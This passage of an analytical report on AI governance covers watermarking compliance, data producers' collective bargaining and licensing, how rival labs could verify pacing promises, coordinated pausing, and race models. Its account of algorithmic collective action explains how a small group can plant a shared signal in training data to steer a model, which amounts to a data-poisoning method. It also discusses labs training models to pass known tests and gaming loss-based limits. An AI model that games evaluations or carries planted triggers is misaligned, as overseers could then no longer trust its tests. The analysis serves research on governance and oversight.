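By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code that covers generators, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Meta also signed, although it had refused the EU's earlier code on general-purpose models. It has more to gain from this one, because its platforms can use other firms' marks to label what people post. The threat of fines may also have mattered, since Meta signed only days before the duty took effect (PPC Land, 2026). xAI had not signed, although the Grok files in *Drowning in AI Slop* carried C2PA metadata.

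The law has changed what labs do with text, but some labs have changed more than others. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark text worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the mark to Europe. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, though developers who build on its models can turn the mark on anywhere. OpenAI offers its text detector only to research institutions and similar bodies it approves. Teachers therefore can't use it to check essays, which spares OpenAI's users much of the scrutiny they disliked in 2023.

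Early compliance with the duty to provide detectors was poor. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* described a census conducted with the human rights group WITNESS. Indicator and WITNESS found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. The test came within two weeks of the deadline, so some companies may have been late rather than unwilling.

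The next stages target weaknesses that generators can't fix by themselves. According to IPTC (2026), signatories to the EU code could satisfy the 2027 requirement with a public signpost in each file that shows readers which detector to use. They must also, where feasible, preserve existing metadata when their AI systems transform someone's file. California's duty on large platforms could matter more. In the threshold example, if platforms show all marks instead of half, universal marking goes from a loss of 1 for each firm to a gain of 9.

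## Can data producers gain by acting together?

A single refusal barely affects a lab, so data producers would have more bargaining power if many refused together. But each may be tempted to sell separately, or to let others do the refusing.

### Ten publishers and one lab

Suppose ten publishers hold overlapping material. A lab gains 100 if it can train on the material of at least eight of them, and nothing otherwise. If all ten are willing to sell and one drops out, the lab loses nothing, because nine remain. Each publisher's marginal contribution, the difference it makes when all the others take part, is therefore zero, although the ten together contribute 100.

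Competition among publishers is one reason why they may get low prices when they sell individually. If ten publishers each ask for 10 and the lab buys from only eight, the other two have a reason to offer their material for 9. Others then undercut them, and the price falls towards what it costs a publisher to supply the material. A publisher's price can therefore be low because the publisher is easy to replace, even if this kind of material is useful to the lab.

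Three publishers can change this by refusing together, because that leaves the lab with only seven. If the three bargain as a unit and split the 100 evenly with the lab, they get 50, or almost 17 each. The other seven get almost nothing because they are still replaceable.

Such a small coalition is fragile, though. The lab needs only one of the three publishers, so it can offer one of them 20 to sell separately. That publisher then gets 20 instead of about 17, the lab pays 20 instead of 50, and the other two get nothing. A larger coalition is harder to break. If six publishers join, the lab must win over four of them, and if all ten join, it must win over eight. But with ten members, an even split with the lab gives each publisher only 5.

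Refusing to sell can also help a publisher's competitors. If two publishers never sell, each of the other eight becomes essential to the lab and can demand a high price, while the two that refused earn nothing. The eight may also demand too much. If each demands 15, the total is 120 and the lab buys nothing. A joint licence with one price avoids that outcome, so the lab can gain from joint bargaining too.

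### Withholding and redirecting data

Real training data has no sharp threshold like the one in the example. Each extra page usually helps a little, and less than the one before. *Data Leverage* (2020), by Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and co-authors, describes the power people have over technology companies because they supply the companies' data. People can withhold or delete their data, which the paper calls a data strike. They can also give their data to a competitor, or alter it to make it less useful to the company.

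The effect of a data strike depends on how a model's performance changes with the amount of data. Suppose a model's error falls by 20 percent each time its training data grows tenfold. If a random tenth of the data disappears, the error rises by only about 1 percent. If half disappears, it rises by 7 percent. A strike by a small random group would therefore be hard to notice.

A strike can have more effect if it targets one part of a system's performance. *Data Leverage* gives the example of users who try to worsen a film service's recommendations for only one genre. Publishers who hold most of the recent news in a language with few speakers might similarly affect how well a chatbot handles that language, even if their articles are a tiny fraction of its training data.

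The same diminishing returns that weaken a data strike help people who give their data to a competitor instead. In simulations that Vincent and Hecht published in 2021, a small competitor with data from 20 percent of the original company's users could in some cases get 80 percent of the way to that company's best performance. Publishers could do something equivalent by licensing their work to a lab's rivals but not to the lab. This works only if the lab can't use the work without a license, and no strike removes what existing models have already learned.

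### Small groups with a shared signal

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied what a group can achieve by coordinating changes to its data. One example is a group of freelancers whose résumés a platform's model sorts by skill. In the simplest case, members add the same signal to their data and attach a label the group has chosen. The group succeeds if the model learns to give that label to anything that carries the signal.

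Three quantities determine how well this works. The group's share of the data is α. The share of ordinary data that already contains the signal is ξ, so a rare signal has a low ξ. The third, Δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal points to some other label. If the model makes the best possible use of its data, the group's success rate is at least

1 − ξ × Δ × (1 − α)/α.

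The table gives this lower bound for the least favourable case, in which Δ is 1.

| Ordinary data that already contains the signal | Group is 0.1% of the data | Group is 0.5% | Group is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 80% | 98% |
| 1% | No guarantee | No guarantee | 81% |

A very small group can have a large effect if almost nobody else's data contains the signal, because the group then supplies most of the evidence about what the signal means. The guarantee is weaker for models that are less than ideal.

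Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés, with more than 2,000 training runs of a small language model. Groups that could change both the text and the label consistently steered the model with less than 0.5 percent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Groups that could change only the text had to alter about a tenth of the résumés in their target category, or between 1 and 5 percent of all résumés. Even then, they could reliably get their chosen skill onto the model's list of predictions but not to the top of it.

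These results show control over how a model treats one rare signal, which is much narrower than the power to make the whole model worse. A publisher also usually has no say in how a lab labels its text. Withholding data puts pressure on a lab only if the lab is worse off without it, so forcing a lab to pay would generally take much more than 0.5 percent of publishers.

The researchers also worked out when a person would join. Suppose joining costs *c*, members get a benefit equal to the group's success rate, and outsiders get a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is then worthwhile if the success rate exceeds *c*/(1 − γ). If *c* is 0.1, the success rate must exceed 20 percent when outsiders get half the benefit and 50 percent when they get 80 percent of it. When they get 95 percent, no success rate is high enough. If the group can reach the threshold, a sponsor can pay early members until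 it does, after which everyone else has a reason to join.

### When groups get in each other's way

Data producers are unlikely to form a single group. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found, in experiments with language models and recommender systems, that two groups with different aims can undermine each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extended the lower bound to cover such conflicts. The new bound subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the groups that want a different label and with how often those groups' data contains the first group's signal.

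For example, a group with 1 percent of the data and a signal that appears in 0.01 percent of ordinary data can count on a success rate of 99 percent when it acts alone. If a second group with 3 percent of the data wants a different label, and a tenth of its altered data happens to contain the first group's signal, the first group can count on only 69 percent. The overlap does not lower the guaranteed rate if both groups want the same label, so they can cooperate without merging.

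Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that groups coordinate perfectly and know the whole population's data. *Sync or Sink* (2025) adds noise to the model, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives guarantees from limited samples. In an experiment with a music recommender, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that altering one playlist had little effect, but altering many together could get a song recommended more often. All this work concerns classifiers and recommenders, so it is weak evidence about frontier models, which learn from far more varied data.

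### What data producers have tried

Data producers have mostly tried to get paid through licences, technical barriers and lawsuits. The table shows how far the main attempts had got by late 2026.

| Attempt | Who pays | Amount | What the payment covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Licensing Collective | Yahoo | Undisclosed, tied to revenue | Use in AI search |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | AI search firms, in trials | Not published | Use in search results and by AI agents |
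| Individual deals | Labs and other AI companies | Up to $250 million or more over several years | Varies, but less often training |
| Authors' class action | Anthropic | $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book | Past use of pirated copies |

### A joint licence

The most ambitious joint scheme is Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025 that adds licence terms to a site's robots.txt file. According to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*, a site can offer its content free, ask for credit, or charge by subscription, per crawl or each time an AI system uses the content in an answer. A non-profit, the RSL Collective, would negotiate for its members much as ASCAP and BMI negotiate for songwriters.

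Publishers joined quickly. By December 2025, more than 1,500 organisations had endorsed the standard, according to RSL Collective (2025). Endorsing a standard requires very little of a publisher, though, and members can still sell separately because the partnerships are non-exclusive (Guaglione, 2025, *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*). In the ten-publisher example, a coalition can't credibly threaten to withhold anything if its members can all make their own deals.

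The collective got its first paying customer, Yahoo, fourteen months after the launch. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use members' content in Scout, its AI search engine. By then the collective had over 3,000 participating media brands and publishers, according to the Japanese trade site Media Innovation (2026), and was renaming itself the Internet Licensing Collective. The deal shows that the collective can draw up a workable licence, but Yahoo isn't a frontier developer and had supported RSL from the start, so the deal doesn't show that the collective can get a reluctant lab to negotiate.

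The collective divides the fee based on how much of a publisher's content the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher (Guaglione, quoted in Deck, 2026). A publisher whose article only helps to check a fact might get less than one whose article appears in the answer.

Supporters expect much more money to follow. Veseling (2026), in *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*, reports that RSL's head of partnerships called licensing a "$100 billion opportunity for publishers". Guaglione cites an estimate by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, that collective licences could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. These figures describe what the material might be worth to the companies if publishers could negotiate a share. In the ten-publisher example, the material is worth 100 to the lab whether the publishers get 50 or nothing.

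### Blocking by default

Cloudflare can coordinate websites even if they don't organise themselves. More than 20 percent of the web sits behind its network, so a default setting can make a very large number of sites block crawlers at once. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from September 15, sites new to its service would block training crawlers on pages with advertisements unless the owner chose otherwise.

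Search engines' crawlers were harder to block because Google, Apple and Microsoft each use a single crawler for both search and training. A site that blocks it risks disappearing from search results. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reports that this arrangement gives Google roughly twice as much data as rival AI companies. Cloudflare at first planned to block these crawlers too when a site refused training, but then offered a less strict option. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a site can now block the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI while admitting the three search crawlers with a request not to train on its pages.

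*Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple honour sites' requests not to train AI on their pages, and that Microsoft aims to add support in early 2027. Cloudflare's new option makes refusal much easier for a small site, but the site has to trust the search companies to keep their word, because they still receive its pages.

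Rijo reports that 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training. If the ten publishers behaved like the average site, fewer than two would refuse, and the lab would still have the eight it needs. But the average may understate the pressure on the lab, because Longpre and colleagues found in the study described earlier that large news sites are much more likely than others to block AI crawlers.

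### Paying by the page or by the answer

Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. A site sets a price, and a crawler either pays it or doesn't get the page. Early participants included Condé Nast, TIME and the Associated Press, according to EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping*. A commenter from a mid-sized publisher wrote on Mumbrella that similar services had produced many demands for payment but "very little actual cash", because crawlers tended to leave when asked to pay. This is only one person's impression, but it is consistent with the ten-publisher example when free substitutes are easily available.

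A year later Cloudflare started turning the scheme into Pay Per Use. Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* that crawling is a poor measure of value because a company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers. Ceramic.ai, an AI search company, would pay participating sites when their content appears in its search results. You.com is testing payments by AI agents for individual pieces of premium content. Conroy calls Pay Per Use an experiment, and neither partner is a frontier lab.

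### Selling alone

Labs have been more willing to sign individual deals. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI platforms in about a year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025, it reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

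Large publishers can command such sums partly because they are harder to replace. A paper with its own reporters in many countries adds value to a lab's data even when the lab can buy access to every other paper. Large publishers can also afford to sue. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI through a commercial deal. Each deal also weakens the bargaining position of publishers without one, because the lab then needs fewer of them.

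Publishers' deals are also moving away from training, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) reports, for instance, that academic publishers agreed to give an AI start-up's agents pay-per-use access to 20 million research papers. One likely reason for the shift is that publishers have more leverage when they withhold new material. A lab that already has a copy of a newspaper's archive can keep training on it, but a chatbot that answers questions about this morning's news needs this morning's articles. This gives news publishers some power over AI search, but it does little for novelists or illustrators, whose older work is as useful for training as their latest.

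### The authors' settlement

The largest payment came from a lawsuit over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate websites. In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to the company's $1.5 billion settlement with the books' authors and publishers. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books, at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed 91 percent of them.

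A class action solves much of the collective action problem. Three authors brought the case, and the settlement also covered the owners of the other books, who didn't have to organise or sue. Free-riding did no harm because the three didn't need the others' help. The payment also didn't depend on how much each book had improved Claude. One book among hundreds of thousands adds close to nothing, but its owner still has a claim under copyright law.

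TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers were getting too much. A bigger limitation for data producers is that the settlement paid for piracy, not for training, so a lab can avoid a similar claim by obtaining its copies legally, which may cost only the price of a book. The settlement therefore gives labs a strong reason to know where their copies came from, but a much weaker one to negotiate with authors. It doesn't end the wider dispute, since Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as one of dozens that copyright owners have brought.

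### Who might lose from joint bargaining

Small producers may get little even when bargaining succeeds. A commenter on Mumbrella complained that small publishers couldn't even get a reply from the main AI companies. A blanket licence helps because a small site can join on the same terms as a large one. But if a licensee paid $10 million, an equal split among 3,000 publishers would give each about $3,300. If the money were split by use instead, and a few large titles supplied most of the answers, most publishers would get less than that. People who write posts on Reddit or Quora depend on the platform to share the money, because the platform grants the licence.

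Licence fees could also protect established labs from new competitors. A lab with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay a flat fee of $50 million, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue could not. A fee of 2 percent of revenue would cost the start-up $200,000. The Internet Licensing Collective has chosen to charge a percentage of revenue. Its co-founder Doug Leeds told Guaglione that the percentage rises as a licensee's revenue grows, so that newcomers can enter the market.

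Established labs collected much of their data before sites began to block them, so even a well-designed fee can't remove their head start. Cloudflare also argues that search companies gain an unfair advantage by using the same crawler for search and training, which encourages newcomers to disguise their own crawlers.

Researchers could also lose. They often can't pay for data, and a ban aimed at commercial labs can also shut out the non-profit archives that researchers rely on. The study of crawler bans by Longpre and colleagues itself relied on an internet archive. Publishers could avoid much of this harm and keep their bargaining power over the labs, since RSL lets a site offer its content free or in return for credit. But they would need a reliable way to tell a researcher's crawler from a company's, and to ensure that a lab didn't later train on the researcher's copy. Labs could get data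 this way, because academic groups helped make most of the fine-tuning datasets that Mahari and colleagues audited.

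## How could labs verify that rivals comply, and what if some stay outside?

Data producers often can't tell what a lab has trained on. Similarly, labs can't see whether a rival is testing as carefully or developing as slowly as it promised. In the assurance version of the two-lab example, a lab adopts the standard only if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secret racing can be worthwhile if the lag between building an AI model and deploying it is long enough.

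Labs that trust each other less need more intrusive inspections. Suppose lab A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that lab B is complying. An inspector who catches two cheats out of three, and never accuses an honest lab, visits B and finds nothing. A should then raise its estimate to 67 percent, which is enough for A to comply too. If A had started at 20 percent, the same clean report would raise its estimate only to 43 percent. A clean report from an inspector who caught nine cheats out of ten would raise it from 20 to 71 percent.

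### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is imperfect because bank supervisors can draw on a regulator's powers, while evaluators invited by a lab can do little except publish.

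Anthropic started with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

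METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to study how fast its models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

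This access revealed things that Anthropic's public statements had not. In August the company said in a public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A lab has an incentive to decide such close calls in its own favour.

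METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe how far they depended on redacted material. A rival therefore can't check these conclusions and has to trust METR's judgement. It also has to trust that the lab didn't hide a project from an evaluation team equivalent to two and a half people.

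### Audits, public measures and incident reports

An audit can be narrower than an embedded evaluation. The auditor tests a particular model or set of controls, so the lab needn't open its whole research programme, but the auditor may miss whatever happens between visits. The lab might also deploy a different model from the one the auditor saw. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing* gives the example of GPT-4, whose audited version differed from the one OpenAI released. One remedy is to take a digital fingerprint of the audited weights and have the cloud provider check that the deployed weights match. Every update changes the fingerprint, though, so the auditor would have to keep coming back.

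Labs can also train a model to pass tests they know about. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some questions private, but then they hold those questions as well as the lab's secrets. Alaga and Schuett warn that auditors are unlikely to have security as good as a top lab's, which makes them a tempting target for thieves.

Measures based on public tests require no access to the labs. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the labs. Public benchmarks also miss any model that a lab keeps for itself, because outsiders can't test it.

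Incident reports show what went wrong in practice, and a lab can usually describe an accident without explaining how it trained the model. But the lab has to notice the incident and admit to it. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had gone public, and an accident with no outside victim might never have become public. A short list of incidents is also ambiguous, since a lab that monitors its models closely will find more problems than one that barely monitors them. Evaluators inside the company could help by checking how closely it monitors its models.

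### Monitoring computing power

Large data centres are hard to hide, and cloud providers already know how many chips each customer uses. Someone monitoring chip use would learn less about a lab's methods than an evaluator would, although Anthropic considers information about its computing power commercially sensitive. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud providers could also help enforce an agreed pause by restricting a lab's access to chips.

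Inspectors can learn little about what a lab's chips are doing from total computing use. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI cut the computing power for its Astra-class models by 59.2 percent because of security concerns. 凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026) reports that the allocation for its other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the cut. Those figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 percent. An outsider who could see only the total would have missed this restraint, and would be just as likely to miss a large breach. The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that labs use for AI research, but inspectors would need to know what each job was for to enforce it.

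Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation can also miss frontier models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reporting rule that started at that level would not have covered them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that many planned laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

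### Coordinated pausing

Observation helps only if labs have agreed what to do about what they see. Under the scheme that Alaga and Schuett propose, labs develop as usual until a test finds a serious danger in one of their models, and then they all stop related work. It has five steps:

1. Labs or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
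2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, doesn't release them, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The developer or a third party notifies the other labs, which pause similar work too.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

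A lab that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, but in a coordinated pause the rivals stop as well. In the two-lab example, this raises the payoff for being careful. Labs also have a reason to share safety methods, because one lab's failure interrupts everyone's work. But a lab can avoid a pause by testing less thoroughly. Some labs might also misuse the scheme by triggering a pause to catch up when they are behind or to hold back competitors when they are ahead.

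Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | Who runs the tests | How rivals find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Labs or a third party | Published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each lab |
| Contract between labs | Auditor | The lab tells them | Other labs, through contractual penalties | The labs together |
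| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all labs | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | Auditor | The regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary version is the easiest to start, but a lab can ignore public pressure when enough money is at stake. A contract makes the promise binding, though a lab may still break it and pay the penalty. In the original two-lab table, a lab gains 1 by defecting against an adopter, so a penalty of slightly more than 1 would be enough to deter it. For a real lab the gain could be billions of dollars, which is why Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue.

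The paper considers a mutual auditor the most promising option in the near term and favours a legal requirement eventually. An auditor would apply the same tests to every lab, and labs wouldn't have to discuss their plans with one another, which might reduce the antitrust risk. But the labs would be giving one organisation the power to halt work worth billions. The paper doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail, or which other models count as similar.

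OpenAI took some of these steps alone in August 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity capability, so OpenAI restricted it to a more secure research environment. No agreement required labs with similar models to take the same precaution.

### Two labs publish their progress

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released figures that labs usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that labs should compare their models by pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower number is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics,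 and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. The test used a small amount of text from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change of pace is an artefact of the measurement, though *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) expresses doubt about this.

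Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises the drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Labs can also shift their loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. Finally, a limit on loss would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

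The first drawback is clear from OpenAI's own models. The table compares each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's capability index, where a higher score is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Anthropic would instead combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and other labs. For now, each lab measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two labs are improving but can't tell which is ahead.

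The labs also disagree about when to slow or pause development, as AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports. Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. Amodei's main proposal, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve later ones, would let labs continue at a slower pace.

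Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on pre-training loss would help but would need expert auditors, because labs could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinitely bad loss. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Labs would also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities could catch up very quickly if a lab broke the limit or somebody stole the methods.

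### Why a limit is harder to agree on

A lab that publishes a measurement gives up some secrecy. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's figures show competitors where it stands, but OpenAI can keep training while it publishes them. A limit, by contrast, can stop a lab's most valuable project, and the unit it is measured in affects whose project stops first.

Suppose one lab owned GPT-4.5 and another owned o3. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would stop GPT-4.5 but not o3, while a rule against models scoring above 145 on the capability index would do the reverse. Each lab would prefer the rule that stops the other, even if both would rather have either rule than none. This is a bargaining problem, so more trust wouldn't settle it.

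Even if labs agree on a measure, they can disagree about the result. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. If labs had agreed to slow down once progress reached 1.5 times its earlier rate, Anthropic could have argued that it was still below the limit. Someone would have to settle that dispute, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who.

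### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement between two American labs wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought a pause was unlikely to let Chinese companies catch up, because they expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China, and Chinese companies to avoid building frontier language models for fear of the Communist Party. The last expectation has not held up, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro is now among the leading models with published weights.

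How far ahead the participating labs are limits how long a partial agreement can delay AI progress. Suppose they are nine months ahead and outsiders keep their usual speed. If the participants stop completely, outsiders catch up after nine months. If they go at half speed, outsiders catch up after 18 months, when both reach the level that the participants would otherwise have reached in nine. Either way, the agreement delays progress by nine months. The delay is longer if outsiders depend on copying the leaders, because they then slow down too, and shorter if they steal what the leaders discover during the pause.

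Open weights create a different gap because nobody can recall them during a pause. Alaga and Schuett therefore say that labs in their scheme shouldn't publish frontier models. If a lab outside the scheme publishes a similar model, a pause can no longer keep that capability from spreading, though it can still delay the next one.

New companies may be able to enter more cheaply than today's leaders assume when they make an agreement. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of roughly $500,000. It also reports that a model trained for about $4 million outperformed every public open base model on perplexity tests. A base model still needs reinforcement learning before it can compete with the best products, so these results don't make Magic a frontier lab. But inspectors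 who looked only for enormous training runs could overlook a company like it.

### Can democratic countries begin alone?

Amodei proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order: placing evaluators inside each lab, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to include authoritarian governments. Amodei believes that if labs used even one or two extra years to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the danger, and that pacing could provide this time without giving up America's lead.

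Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

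The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research takes. With a one-year lead, democratic countries can manage alone if the research takes one year, but not if it takes five, however well their labs cooperate. Evaluators are useful in both cases, because a government that can't verify what its own labs are doing has little to offer in a negotiation about inspections.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* adds the objection that the risks extend well beyond the countries in such a coalition. It calls for a United Nations verification process that draws on experience with arms control, where inspections have had to work between rivals. That would give more of the affected countries a say, but negotiations could easily last longer than the leading labs' head start.

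### When would an outsider join?

An outsider might also restrain itself out of self-interest. In the 2025 RAND model described earlier, mutual caution becomes stable once the expected loss from acceleration exceeds what a country gains by accelerating alone. The 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues allows one state to be ahead. In this model, a state that races causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time if it wins. A state that "pauses" can still win, and it causes no catastrophes because it takes every precaution.

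The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins. Uncertainty is set at 0.1; for scale, racing gives a state 0.15 units of capability if its rival pauses. The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before each state chooses to pause.

| Leader's advantage | Leader pauses if follower does | Leader pauses regardless | Follower pauses if leader does | Follower pauses regardless |
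|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | Always | Always | 3.9 | 17.8 |

Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.1 and both states think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good. The leader then pauses regardless of what the follower does, and the follower pauses too if it can see this. This is the best case for starting a pause alone. If both states think a catastrophe would be only twice as bad, the follower races even if the leader pauses, so the leader races as well.

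A larger lead makes the leader more willing to start a pause but the follower less willing to join it. With an advantage of 0.3, the leader still wins 82 percent of the time if it pauses while the follower races. But the follower has so little chance of winning safely that it joins only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good. If losing safely were worth 30 percent as much as winning, that threshold would fall to about 2.5.

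Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about a race already under way. Each state expects the other to deploy powerful AI if it doesn't do so first, so only the prize for being first affects its decision, however large the disaster they both risk. Suppose either state's AI would carry a 15 percent risk of a disaster in which each state loses 100. A state then expects to lose 15 whether it deploys first or waits for its rival. If the loss would be 1,000, it expects to lose 150 either way.

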